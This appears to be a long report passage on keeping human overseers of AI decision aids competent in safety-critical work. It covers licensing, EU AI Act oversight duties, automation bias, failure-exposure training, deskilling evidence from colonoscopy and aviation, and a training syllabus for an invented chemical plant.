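Christianson and colleagues compare AI operators with military aircrew, whom their services train and evaluate throughout the year. But regular evaluation achieves little if people keep leaving the job. Hawley reported in 2017 that the Army had added incidents like those of 2003 to Patriot training, but that operators still didn't stay in the job long enough to become really proficient. Similar incidents still occurred in tests of software upgrades, especially when events didn't go as planned.

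### Nuclear and aviation licences

Nuclear and air traffic control regulators already license people for narrowly defined jobs. The NRC licenses each reactor operator after a written examination and a practical operating test, and the licence is valid only for the facility it names. Under the long-standing rules for existing plants, it lasts six years. Holders take an operating test every year and a comprehensive written examination at least every two years. To keep the licence active, they must work at least five 12-hour shifts or seven 8-hour shifts each quarter.

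An air traffic controller in the European Union needs a rating for the kind of service, such as approach control, and a *unit endorsement* for the place where they work. The endorsement lapses unless the controller keeps working there and passes regular assessments. When equipment or procedures change, the safety assessment can require conversion training. Controllers who doubt that they can work safely must stop working and tell their employer. This duty is close to the authority to refuse in the sample.

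Regulators wrote these schemes, which define competence by tests, before AI aids of this kind existed. A licence holder may never have had to show that they can recognise wrong advice from a learned model. A nuclear plant operator with a new diagnostic aid could therefore be in the same position as the Patriot crews, with a demanding licence that does not test for the relevant error.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is working on rules for AI itself. In a paper for aviation authorities in Asia and the Pacific, EASA (2026) describes four levels:

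| Level | What the AI does | Example at the invented plant |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gathers and analyses information without a link to decisions | Software that sorts old sensor records |
| 1 | Supports a person's analysis or decisions | The diagnostic aid |
| 2 | Decides or acts automatically under human oversight | An aid that cuts the feed while an operator watches |
| 3 | Operates with little or no human intervention in real time | A confined controller that cuts the feed by itself |

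An authorisation for one level should not automatically carry over to another, because the operator's job changes between levels. An operator who is good at deciding whether to follow advice may be poor at stopping an action that has already begun.

EASA also thinks organisations should qualify some AI tools, not only the people who use them. A tool may not need qualification if staff fully and independently verify its output. If they rely on the output in safety-related work without verifying it, the tool needs qualification to a level that matches the risk. In the invented plant, type C therefore requires the strongest evidence about the aid, because the operator has no time to check its output and no examination of the operator can make up for that.

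In November 2025, EASA published NPA 2025-07, a notice of proposed amendment with detailed specifications for trustworthy AI. Bailey (2025) reported in *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* that a second notice, due in 2026, would bring this general framework into the rules for each branch of aviation. EASA's September 2026 overview of its recent AI work doesn't mention a second notice, but it lists a draft concept paper from June in which EASA (2026) extends its guidance to level 3, including operations where the human user is remote or absent.

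EASA's overview warns that a human placed "in the loop" also needs a clear and workable role, with training, responsibility and the ability to override. It suggests that regulators ask whether that role is realistic in abnormal conditions, but it doesn't say how they would measure whether a particular pilot or controller is competent to fill it.

### What the EU AI Act requires of people

The EU's AI Act distinguishes *providers*, who develop or sell an AI system, from *deployers*, who use it at work. Three of its articles concern who is qualified, and *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* changed the wording of one and the dates of the other two.

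Article 4 of the AI Act has applied since February 2025 and originally required organisations to ensure that their staff had a sufficient level of AI literacy. Even that version did not require an exam or a certificate, according to CMS's *European Commission clarifies literacy requirements under the AI Act*. Since July 2026, organisations only have to "take measures to support the development of AI literacy" and need not guarantee any particular level in any individual. A plant could therefore comply by offering a sensible course, even if half of its operators did not understand it.

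*Article 14*, in the European Commission's consolidated text, requires a provider to design a high-risk system so that overseers can understand its limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. The system must also enable them to "remain aware" of automation bias. Awareness is a weak safeguard, since many of the Berlin students followed a wrong diagnosis despite a warning to check every diagnosis.

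*Article 26*, on the European Commission's AI Act site, requires deployers to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support", but it doesn't define any of these terms. *Recital 91 Definition of special responsibilities and obligations for deployers*, an explanatory passage from the start of the Act, published on ai-act-law.eu, adds only that competence includes "an adequate level of AI literacy". For some uses of remote biometric identification, such as matching a face in a crowd, two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, but the Act doesn't specify what each of them must be able to do.

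Articles 14 and 26 will apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses that the Act lists, such as some in critical infrastructure, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in certain regulated products. The original dates were in August 2026 and August 2027. Most systems already on the market when the articles start to apply will be exempt unless their design changes significantly. The 2026 amendments also require the Commission to issue guidelines on Article 26, so it may explain competence in more detail.

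The duty in Article 26 does not apply in every cockpit or control room, because the amended Act leaves most requirements for AI in aircraft and machinery to the rules for those products. Future aviation rules on AI safety components must take account of the Act's design requirements, which include Article 14 but not Article 26. Aviation law therefore still governs pilots' competence.

Whether Article 26 would cover the invented aid depends on what product it belongs to and how its supplier describes it. Calling it a tool for "performance optimisation" would not be enough to avoid the high-risk category, because AI counts as a safety component under the amended Act if its failure would endanger health and safety. Putting an operator between the aid and the reactor would not avoid the category either, because human involvement does not change a system's classification under the Commission's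 draft guidelines, as Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system* (2026) explains.

Without a definition of competence, companies can treat a job title as proof of it. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* observes that teams often point to an organisational chart and assume that is enough. A chart shows who is in charge of the reactor, but not whether that person is competent. A signed authorisation backed by test results would be much better evidence, and the plant can write one without waiting for the guidelines.

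### Responsibility without control

An overseer who cannot influence a decision may still take the blame for it. After the F-18 was lost, an Army board recommended a reprimand for the tactical director because it judged that there had been enough evidence to abort the missile in flight. Hawley considered this hindsight and thought the crews in both incidents had done what their training and commanders had taught them. US Central Command's investigation of the Tornado incident found that the crew had followed existing procedures and rules of engagement, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

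Vague rules make this outcome more likely. American air-defence systems had to operate under "positive human control", which Hawley says nobody clearly defined. In his experience, developers and users thought they had met the requirement if there was "a warm body at the system's control station". That person could do little to prevent an error but was the obvious one to blame for it. Johannes Walter, a researcher quoted in IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, warns that too many people see human oversight as a panacea and stop worrying about the AI.

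The usual answer is that whoever has the duty must also have the authority and time to carry it out. In the opinion article *AI's human in the loop means you*, McClune (2026) argues that in practice organisations penalise the person who overrides the system. The invented plant could do this unintentionally. If operators' bonuses depend on output, an operator who stops using the aid and slows the reactor loses money, even if the authorisation includes the right to refuse. The plant could just as easily allow too little time. An engineer given 10 minutes for a check that takes 20 is under pressure to approve advice without reading it. Article 26 mentions authority and support but not time, although a deployer could reasonably treat time as part of the support.

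The plant should not protect operators from all blame, because feeling personally accountable reduced errors in the research that Stein cites. It can keep that benefit by holding people responsible only for what they control. An engineer who approves a type B diagnosis without looking at the data, despite having the time, should be held responsible, but an operator who follows a wrong recommendation to cut the feed, as the rule requires, should not. The manager who set the rule should explain why it was reasonable to accept that 17% of type C advice would be wrong.

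Another proposal moves part of the burden from the individual to the organisation. *The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight* describes the researcher Ben Green's idea that an organisation should have to justify and evaluate its use of an AI system, subject to democratic review and approval. For a private chemical plant, a regulator could do the reviewing instead, requiring managers to show, before they install the aid, that real operators can do the job it leaves them.

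The qualification test can supply that evidence. If experienced operators keep failing the type C scenarios, the plant should first suspect a problem with the job and change the aid, the rule or the time available. Some jobs may be impossible to train people for. After more than 35 years with Patriot, Hawley wrote that he was no longer sure what "adequately trained" means for someone who supervises a nearly autonomous system, because people are so poor at staying vigilant and stepping in at the right moment.

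## Training operators to expect and handle AI errors

Once the plant has set its pass standards, it has to train people to meet them. The easiest training to buy is a general course on AI. In one trial, physicians who had taken such a course still followed wrong AI advice, but the trial is weaker evidence about the course than it seems.

### What a course on AI achieves

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate a model's output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. For half of the physicians, the researchers had put serious errors into three of the six recommendations. About 70% of participants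 in both groups consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician, a digest of medical research.

Averaged over all six cases, physicians with sound recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those with the flawed set scored 73.3%. If the flawed set did not lower scores in the three cases without errors, it lowered them by about 23 percentage points on average in the other three.

The trial shows that flawed AI advice can still worsen physicians' performance after 20 hours of training. It cannot show whether the course helped, because everyone in the trial had taken it. The same errors might have reduced untrained physicians' performance twice as much, or no more. Measuring the course's effect would have required both trained and untrained physicians, with some in each group receiving sound advice and others flawed advice.

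In a reply, Zwaan and colleagues objected that wrong information from any source might have had this effect. This is plausible, since the experiment Sánchez describes found that wrong advice did similar harm whether physicians attributed it to an AI or to a human expert. If the objection is right, a course on how language models work would address the wrong problem, and operators would instead need practice in checking all advice against evidence, including advice from colleagues.

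*The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* reports a related trial in which 58 trained physicians in Pakistan worked through up to six cases. Those who could consult a language model scored 71.4%, and those with only conventional resources scored 42.6%. Both groups had the training, so the difference measures the effect of access to the model, not the effect of training.

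*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) reports an American trial in which access to GPT-4 raised the median score by only two points, compared with a gain of 29 points in Pakistan. According to Advisory Board (2024), none of the American doctors had received explicit training in using ChatGPT. The difference between the two gains cannot simply be credited to training, because physicians with the model scored about the same in both countries. Most of the difference comes from the physicians without it, who scored 74% in the United States and 43% in Pakistan and so had very different room for improvement.

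The model alone outscored the trained physicians by 11.5 points, so they also missed some of the possible benefit. They did better than the model in 31% of cases, according to LUMS, the Lahore university where lead researcher Ihsan Ayyub Qazi works. Qazi said these cases involved red flags and contextual factors that the AI seems to have missed. In the invented plant, the equivalent would be a sensor replaced yesterday or a catalyst that is new to the aid. Training can teach operators to look for such facts, but only if it covers the plant itself.

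Most people probably don't need a course to know that AI makes mistakes. In a Saudi survey, *Awareness, attitudes, and utilization of large language models among healthcare students*, 75% of students acknowledged that language models may give incorrect information, and 72% said they would not trust them blindly. The paper also offers a possible reason why the standard ChatGPT warning had no effect on medical students in an earlier trial. Those students already gave the chatbot's advice less weight than people usually give to advice, so the warning may have had little trust to reduce.

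### Practising with an aid that fails

In *failure-exposure training*, trainees practice with an aid that actually fails, instead of only being warned that it might. Two Berlin experiments from 2008, each with 24 participants, tested this with the simulated life-support system that the same laboratory used in its later work.

*Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, by Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, describes an experiment in which some participants encountered false diagnoses from a diagnostic aid during training, while others were only told that failures could occur. Those who had encountered false diagnoses later checked the aid's diagnoses more thoroughly. But they still relied on the aid to alert them to faults, and did not check the system more often when it reported nothing.

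Bahner and colleagues then tested the reverse. Engineering students spent one four-hour session learning to find and manage faults by hand. On another day they practised with the aid in three 20-minute units, with ten faults in total. The experimenters warned everyone that the aid could fail and told them to cross-check it. For half of the students, the aid stayed silent during two of the ten faults. These students wrote down every fault they noticed, and after each unit an experimenter told them how well they had done.

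The students then worked for 100 minutes. The aid handled nine faults correctly and missed the tenth. Among students who had only received the warning, 80% failed to notice that fault before the system reached an extremely critical state, compared with 18% of those who had practised with missed alarms. The practised students also checked the system more often in the two minutes before each fault, making about 19 requests for information per minute compared with 14.

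The advantage of practice had nearly disappeared by the next missed alarm, when 22% of the warned students and 18% of the practised ones overlooked the problem. The warned students had apparently learned from one real failure most of what the others had learned from practice. For plant operators, learning this in a simulator is still preferable.

Practice with missed alarms did not measurably improve how students handled wrong advice. When the aid gave a false diagnosis at the end, 74% of students followed it, in almost equal shares from both groups. Most of those who followed it had skipped some of the readings they needed to check it, but about 20% had opened every reading that contradicted it. Students who caught the error had checked 89% of the relevant readings during the first nine faults, compared with 49% for those who followed the diagnosis. How closely students watched for missed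 alarms was unrelated to whether they caught the false diagnosis, so a plant cannot assume that the operators who watch most closely for missed alarms are also the best at checking diagnoses.

In a later experiment, 45 participants trained for 3.5 hours on a simulated process with an automatic system for repairing faults. The system worked perfectly for some participants, sometimes misdiagnosed faults for others, and sometimes failed to detect faults for the rest. A week later, everyone took a three-hour test that included both kinds of failure. Participants who had trained with missed faults were very prone to accept a wrong diagnosis. Misdiagnoses also led to many more errors than missed faults did.

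The three kinds of training initially produced different levels of trust in the automation, but those differences disappeared during the test. A trust questionnaire at the end of a course would therefore poorly predict how much operators will trust the aid after a few hours of work.

### Whether each kind of failure needs its own practice

Bahner and colleagues conclude that training should cover every function of an aid and how each one can fail. Operators at the invented plant would have to practise with wrong recommendations and with faults for which the aid recommends nothing.

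The experiments behind this rule are small. The 18% probably means 2 students out of 11, so the true figure could plausibly be between 2% and 52%. The advantage over the warned group at the first missed alarm was still statistically significant. The evidence that practice does not carry over is weaker, because it rests partly on finding no difference. An experiment of this size would probably not have detected an effect even if practice with missed alarms had cut the share who followed the false diagnosis from 74% to 40%. Bahner and colleagues also cite a 1996 experiment in which distrust did spread from one function of a system to another.

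Practice with false diagnoses and practice with missed alarms each improved only the corresponding kind of checking, which supports the rule, and the results of the test a week later fit the same pattern. But the participants were mostly or entirely new to the simulation, and experienced operators may generalise better. The rule still seems worth adopting on this evidence, because following it takes perhaps an hour per operator and ignoring it could leave operators unprepared for half of the aid's failures.

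*Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a review published two years after these experiments, seems to contradict them. It states that automation bias "cannot be prevented by training or instructions". The psychologist Dietrich Manzey co-authored both the review and the Berlin experiments, and the two positions are compatible if "prevented" means eliminated. In the later Berlin experiment, seeing the aid fail early made students less likely to follow a later wrong diagnosis, but did not rule it out.

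None of these experiments tested participants more than a week after training. Research on misinformation offers some hope that the effect can last longer. Showing people a little false content and then revealing that it is false can make them less susceptible to such content, and the benefit seems to outlast the session. *The Double-Edged Sword of Anthropomorphism in LLMs* suggests doing the same for language models, by explaining how they produce false statements and then showing an example. This resembles failure-exposure training, but the paper presents the idea as speculation.

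### Teaching people where the AI goes wrong

Operators might catch more errors if they knew in advance where the aid tends to make them. Mozannar, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding*, built a method that produces such lessons automatically. They first recorded how people decided with and without the AI. Software then placed similar cases close together and searched for groups in which people relied on the AI too much or too little. A language model described each group and refined the description with counterexamples. New users learned the resulting rules during *onboarding*, before they started work.

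Onboarding raised the accuracy of people and AI together by 5.2% when they spotted traffic lights in noisy images, but it had no effect when people answered exam questions with help from a language model. In an earlier study by some of the same researchers, participants had to work out the AI's weak areas and describe them. Only half described them correctly, and those who did performed significantly better. So a plant should give its operators a written description of the AI's weak areas instead of relying on them to infer these from examples.

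Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, investigated why onboarding had failed for the exam questions. They judge whether a pattern of errors is worth teaching by two numbers:

coverage = errors that fit the pattern ÷ all the AI's errors

error ratio = wrong answers that fit the pattern ÷ right answers that fit it

A pattern with low coverage seldom matters, and one with a low error ratio would make people distrust advice that is mostly good. Stringham and colleagues used a minimum error ratio of 0.5, which means the AI is wrong once in three attempts, but they accept that a lower minimum may be reasonable where mistakes are dangerous.

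In the invented plant, type C as a whole has a coverage of 34% and an error ratio of only 0.2. A narrower pattern can be more useful. Suppose the log shows that the aid often misreads heat exchangers in the week after cleaning. If the aid makes 1.2 type B diagnoses per shift about these exchangers and 0.4 per shift are wrong, the error ratio is 0.5 and the pattern covers nearly half of all type B errors. An engineer can remember this pattern and see from the maintenance log when it applies.

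The exam questions contained patterns worth teaching, but the method Mozannar and colleagues used to find them recovered known patterns only moderately well. Giving a language model the wrong answers and asking what they had in common often worked better. Plant engineers who use either method should check the proposed patterns against the log before teaching them.

Stringham and colleagues also thought that the earlier study had measured the wrong thing, because someone may know that the AI is likely to be wrong but still be unable to answer the question. They therefore asked 20 people, mostly doctoral students and their friends, whether they would use the AI for each of 20 questions. After a lesson on the AI's strengths and weaknesses, 18 of the 20 people became better at anticipating its failures.

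Some of that gain may have come from seeing the same questions again, and the study had no untrained group. More worryingly, people became worse at anticipating failures on four subjects. On machine learning questions, their accuracy fell from 50% to 8%, apparently because they applied descriptions that did not clearly fit. An engineer could make the same mistake with the rule about cleaning and reject good diagnoses of any exchanger with recent maintenance. The lesson should therefore include cases where the rule seems to apply but does not, such as an exchanger where someone replaced a gasket but cleaned nothing.

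### Feedback and first answers

Trainees need someone to tell them when the AI has misled them, because they often can't tell for themselves. Hayden, Blanco and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, gave 185 medical students a lecture on AI's abilities and limits, followed by a practice case. The students ranked possible diagnoses, consulted a chatbot and ranked them again. Accuracy improved for 65 students and worsened for 26. Both groups rated the AI as more influential than did students whose accuracy stayed the same, so a high rating did not show that the AI had helped.

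The exercise had no comparison group, so it doesn't show that such practice protects anyone later, but it is an easy training format to run. The first ranking shows the instructor what each student thought before seeing the advice, and Hayden and colleagues recommend a teacher-led discussion afterwards.

Committing to an answer before seeing the AI's may also make trainees less deferential. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes research in which people who saw the AI's recommendation first tended to defer to it more. Physicians did too, particularly when they saw a language model's explanation first. Some operators may find it tedious to write down a diagnosis before every piece of advice on shift, but in training the exercise is meant to take that extra time.

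None of the experiments described here establishes the best timing for feedback. The Berlin students received it after each 20-minute unit. Shaw and Nave's participants received it after every puzzle, but together with a reward. Feedback after every practice case is a reasonable choice, mainly because trainees can still remember which readings they looked at and why.

The feedback has to cover good advice as well as bad. *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance* (2026) found that misleading recommendations lowered accuracy from 51% to 34% among non-experts in an art task and from 51% to 44% among professionals in a dermatology task. In the art task, people who did better on the five misleading trials tended to do worse on the 19 trials in which the AI was right (correlation −0.42). Some of them were probably less willing to take any advice. Such trainees would get the best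 marks in a course that rewarded them only for catching errors.

Experience on the job cannot fully replace this training. In another of the stress tests, the AI's quality dropped partway through the task. People's performance fell sharply and recovered only in part.

### Training the crew together

The invented plant's operators and engineers depend on one another as well as on the aid, so methods for training human teams might help them. The National Academies report describes three. *Procedural training* repeats standard tasks until everyone performs them the same way. In *cross-training*, people learn one another's duties. *Perturbation training* deliberately disrupts a task so that the team has to find another way to coordinate. In at least one direct comparison, perturbation training worked better than cross-training.

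Procedural training suits type C because everybody should respond in the same way within a minute. Cross-training suits type B because an operator who has watched an engineer analyse a heat exchanger knows which data to save for the engineer and when to call. For perturbation training, an instructor could cut off the temperature data halfway through an analysis, or tell the engineer that the decision is now due in ten minutes. The crew would have to notice that a type B recommendation had become type C and agree on who starts the fallback.

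Exercises can also reveal whether each person thinks somebody else is checking. The instructor can give the operator and the engineer a wrong diagnosis and ask each separately, before they discuss it, who has looked at the raw data. This exercise is based on Stein's argument about diffused responsibility, not on a tested training method.

In 2021, the National Academies committee found a lot of knowledge about training human teams but no resources explicitly devoted to training teams of people and AI. It did not know how training affects trust in an AI within a team, or when training with varied disruptions prepares people better than training with a standard procedure. It said that teams need to train with both accurate and inaccurate AI to cope when the AI fails, and that courses would need constant revision as AI systems change.

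The onboarding experiments have since partly shown what to teach individuals. The studies described here add little about training whole crews, because their participants worked alone. Trainers therefore have to rely on research with human teams, and on judgement, to choose crew exercises.

### A syllabus for the invented plant

The table sets out the practice for operators and for the engineers who handle type B. "Evidence" in the last column means that experiments support the method. The exact numbers are judgements, except for the number of missed alarms, which comes from the Berlin experiment.

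| Failure | Practice | Feedback | Pass standard | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong type A advice | 40 recommendations, 8 of them wrong | After each one | Catch at least 7 of 8 and reject at most 1 of the 32 correct ones | Evidence for exposure, from small student samples |
| A fault with no recommendation | 10 faults in three 20-minute units, 2 with the aid silent | After each unit | Notice both in time | Evidence, from one small experiment |
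| Wrong type B diagnosis | 12 diagnoses, 4 of them wrong, each after the engineer's own | After each one, using maintenance records | The 30-case authorisation test | Some evidence for exposure and for answering first |
| Aid or second sensor unavailable | 4 scenarios | After each one | Use the fallback in time in all 4 | Judgement |
| Type C advice | 12 scenarios, first with pauses and then at full speed | After each one, on whether the trainee followed the rule | The 12-scenario authorisation test | Judgement |

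An operator needs about six hours for this training. The type A practice takes two hours at three minutes per check, the missed alarms take one hour, and the scenarios take about three hours, including discussion. The engineer's type B practice takes four hours, followed by the ten-hour test.

Experiencing a few AI failures in training may be enough to change how operators behave. Two silent faults had a large effect in Berlin, and Reichenbach and colleagues found that failures affect trust more strongly than correct advice does. None of these experiments compared different numbers of failures, such as two and ten, so the best number is unknown.

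It takes more cases to measure an operator's skill than to change their behaviour. Someone who catches four wrong recommendations out of four could still have a true catch rate as low as 47%, and someone who catches eight out of eight could have one as low as about 69%. The pass standard can also fail good operators. One who catches 90% of wrong type A advice and rejects 1% of correct advice would fail the type A exercise about 22% of the time. The plant should give operators who fail the first attempt more practice, then retest them on new cases.

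The cases should be mistakes the aid has actually made, since errors invented by an instructor may be easier to spot. If engineers check everything for about 17 shifts, they can expect to collect around eight wrong type A recommendations and 14 wrong type B diagnoses, which is enough for the practice and the authorisation test.

During training, a fifth of the type A recommendations are wrong, compared with 2% in normal work, so trainees could leave with too little trust in the aid. The instructor should tell them the real rate and finish with a run of 100 recommendations, two of them wrong. The run takes about half an hour if the screen shows the second sensor's reading. It also lets operators experience how dull checking is when nearly every recommendation is correct, which the faster exercises cannot do.

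### Training the fallback for type C

Operators cannot learn to detect wrong type C advice through practice, because the evidence that it is wrong arrives too late. Training can only make their response fast and correct. The practice scenarios cover the same situations as the authorisation test. Trainees first work through them with pauses in which they name the rule that applies, then repeat them at full speed until they can act within a minute.

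After first cutting the feed by a third, operators have to watch the temperature and decide what to do next. The temperature gives them evidence for this decision, so practice can improve their judgement. The temperature should keep rising after the first cut in some training scenarios and level off in others.

After a type C scenario, the instructor should mark whether the trainee followed the rule, and teach the aid's actual accuracy in a separate lesson. If the instructor reveals each time whether the cut was necessary, trainees will look for signs that distinguish necessary cuts from unnecessary ones. They may well find signs that fit only by chance, since 12 scenarios would contain only about two wrong recommendations at the plant's rates. An operator who then refuses advice because "it looked like the false one in training" could ignore a real runaway reaction.

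At least one of the silent faults should also be a runaway reaction. An operator who has practised only with recommendations to cut the feed may wait for one that never comes, instead of acting on the temperature alarm and the written procedure. The Berlin results suggest that practice with wrong recommendations would not prepare operators for a missing one.

Training should not have to make up for a poor screen or an unworkable rule. The National Academies committee says that training can never replace proper design and testing of the AI system. Physicians who already had AI training still did better when Qazi and colleagues added cues about the quality of the advice, so changing the display can help people who have already been trained.

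The plant can also measure what its own syllabus achieves, which the physician trials could not do for their course. With 20 operators, it could choose ten at random to train first, give all 20 the same simulator test and then train the rest. Ten people per group are enough to detect a difference as large as the one for the first missed alarm in Berlin, but probably not a difference half that size. Repeating the test some months later, before any refresher, would show how much of the training had lasted. Nobody measured that beyond a week in the experiments described here.

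## Keeping the skills to work without the AI

Trained operators still need practice without the aid, because it now does much of the work they trained for. They need unaided skill to take over when the aid fails and to judge its advice during normal operation. If engineers lost this skill, type B advice would become type C, even with the same software and deadline.

*Deskilling* is the loss of a skill through disuse. According to *AI as Teammate* (2026), a paper on medical training, it is fairly easy to detect because earlier assessments show that the person used to do better. No such record exists for a junior engineer who has had the aid since the first day and never learned to diagnose alone. Even a skilled operator may be unready to take over after hours of not following the process closely, because the operator may have lost *situation awareness*, the human factors term for knowing what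 state a process is in and where it is heading. Skills take months to fade, but situation awareness can be lost within minutes, so a yearly refresher course cannot deal with both.

### Endoscopists in Poland and Norway

The best-known evidence of deskilling by AI comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor searches the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The usual measure of performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced AI for spotting growths in late 2021. From then on, the date of the examination determined whether the AI was on or off. The study compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done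 without AI in the three months after.

The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Their detection rate in examinations without AI fell from 28.4% of 795 before the AI was introduced to 22.4% of 648 afterwards, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). With the AI on, the rate was 25.3%. A hospital that compared only the two later rates would have concluded that the AI was helping and missed that both were below the original rate.

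Lost skill is only one possible explanation for the drop. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022 and the centres filled the free slots from their waiting lists, so examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. Doctors may have hurried, but the study had no data on how long they spent looking. The patients also differed between the two periods, although the result held after adjustment for age and sex. Rates fell most at the centres where they had initially been highest, which could be regression to the mean. The five women among the doctors accounted for about two thirds of the drop, with their rate falling from 37.5% to 22.4%. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) calls the study a "contested first signal" and notes that the detection of advanced growths did not significantly decline, which is hard to reconcile with a real loss of skill.

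A Norwegian trial found no clear lasting change in how often doctors detected growths. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after their use of AI. Experienced doctors found at least one growth of 5 mm or more in 28.3% of examinations before AI and 27.2% after it, though the data are also consistent with a fall of about five percentage points. Inexperienced doctors went from 31.9% before AI to 39.5% with it and 36.3% after it, but the remaining gain was not significant after adjustment for differences between patients.

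Both results may be right. The Polish doctors were switching between days with and without AI, while the Norwegians had stopped using it altogether, and Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect may disappear after the AI is removed. That would point more to reduced attention than to lost skill, and reduced attention also seems more likely in doctors with an average of 27.6 years' experience. The AI also made no measurable difference to the experienced Norwegians while they had it, so they may never have relied on it much.

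The doctors in the Polish study were still doing 47% of their examinations without AI. If the AI did cause the fall, frequent unaided work did not prevent it. A plant that plans regular unaided work should therefore measure how well its operators do on unaided cases, not just how many they do.

### What airline pilots forget

Pilots have long worked with automation. Casner, Geven and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator for *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014). Only two said they at least sometimes practised with both the autopilot and the flight director (a display that shows the pilot how to steer) switched off. The group could still fly by hand. When they flew the arrival manually, they strayed off course in 1 of 48 assignments and off speed in 7, compared with 0 and 4 on autopilot.

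The pilots did much worse at the thinking that goes with hand-flying. When they had to navigate by radio beacons without the flight computer, only one completed the arrival, approach and missed approach without a significant error. Nearly all of them could still tune the equipment and fly to a beacon, but problems came later, when they failed to consult the chart, work out where they were and decide what came next.

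The researchers also introduced instrument faults after secretly disabling the automatic warnings. When one altimeter lagged, all 16 pilots said something was wrong, but only 11 checked the other altimeters, and 12 strayed from their assigned altitude. When all the airspeed readings failed, 15 flew close enough to a stall to set off the stall warning. Faulty airspeed readings also preceded the crash of Air France flight 447 in 2009. *Collaborative Work with Highly Automated Marine Navigation Systems* quotes the accident report, which lists the absence of training in manual handling at high altitude among the contributing causes.

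Casner and colleagues had no earlier scores for these pilots, so they could not show that automation had caused the weaknesses. However, pilots reported thoughts unrelated to the flight 20% of the time with the flight computer and 5% without it, and those whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors (correlation 0.56), which hints that automation contributed. A 1971 experiment they describe gives better evidence that skills decay. After trainees had stopped flying for four months, their control skills survived, but their ability to recall procedures, keep track of position and recognise abnormal situations had deteriorated significantly.

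In the invented plant, turning down a feed valve is like hand-flying, and operators will probably remember how to do it. Recalling the written procedure, noticing a wrong temperature and working out why it is wrong are more like navigation. A drill that tests only whether an operator can cut the feed quickly would not test the skills most likely to fade.

### Learning the job with an AI assistant

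Junior operators may never learn to work without the AI. Several recent experiments let some people learn with AI and then tested everyone without it.

| Learners and task | Score after learning with AI | Score after learning without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Programmers, new software library | 50% | 67% |
| Adults, fraction problems | 71% | 77% |
| Undergraduates, technical topic, same day | 63.5% | 56.3% |
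| Undergraduates, one week later | 53.9% | 50.0% |

*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) describes a trial with 52 programmers, mostly junior. AI did not make them significantly faster. InfoQ (2026) reports that those who asked the AI about concepts scored 65% or more, while those who had it write the code scored below 40%. Techzine's *AI coding tools hinder skill development, research shows* gives the average scores.

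The fraction problems come from *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026). After a session of about 15 minutes, people who had mostly asked the AI for answers solved 65% of the test problems alone, while those who had asked for hints solved 76%, about the same as people who had worked without AI. Pay did not depend on correct answers, so some of the loss may have come from unwillingness to try.

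Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, found the opposite overall effect with 211 undergraduates. All had the same time to study a topic and write an essay. Most of those who used AI worked with it, mainly by asking for explanations. The learning gains faded for students who had AI write for them, but they were only 9% of the AI users, probably fewer than ten people.

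People chose how to use the AI in all of these experiments, so weaker learners may simply have been the ones who asked for answers. The pattern is at least consistent. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), an experiment with logic puzzles, found that later unaided skill depended more on how much people had reasoned for themselves than on how often they had asked for help. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 competitive programmers from 2018 to 2025. Those who showed signs of substituting AI for practice tended to improve more slowly, except among programmers linked to elite competition teams.

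AI may help trainees when it directs their attention and leaves them to do the work. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) compared three doctors who had trained with AI that marks growths on the screen to three who had trained without it. In their first 1,000 unaided examinations each, the AI-trained doctors had a detection rate of 35.5%, compared with 30.3% for the others. With three doctors in each group, the difference may reflect the individuals rather than the training. Experience may also matter. Contractor and Reyes cite a study in which an AI drafting assistant improved the later unaided work of senior patent lawyers but not of junior ones.

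These are mostly short experiments on people learning something new, so they provide little evidence about an engineer with 20 years' practice. For the plant's trainees, the experiments support using the aid to explain a diagnosis after the trainee has attempted one.

### Four countermeasures

The table gives the cost of each countermeasure in the invented plant and an early sign that it isn't working.

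| Countermeasure | Cost | Evidence for the interval | Sign that it is failing |
|---|---|---|---|
| One type A case in eight without the aid | 21 minutes a shift | None for this proportion | Unaided accuracy falls, or operators save the cases for quiet hours |
| Simulator sessions every four months | 12 hours a year per operator | Studies of pilots and clinicians after a break | Operators handle familiar faults well and new ones badly |
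| Engineer's own diagnosis before every type B recommendation | Little, as the check takes 20 minutes anyway | None, but every case is the safest choice | First diagnoses become vague, or match the aid's even when it is wrong |
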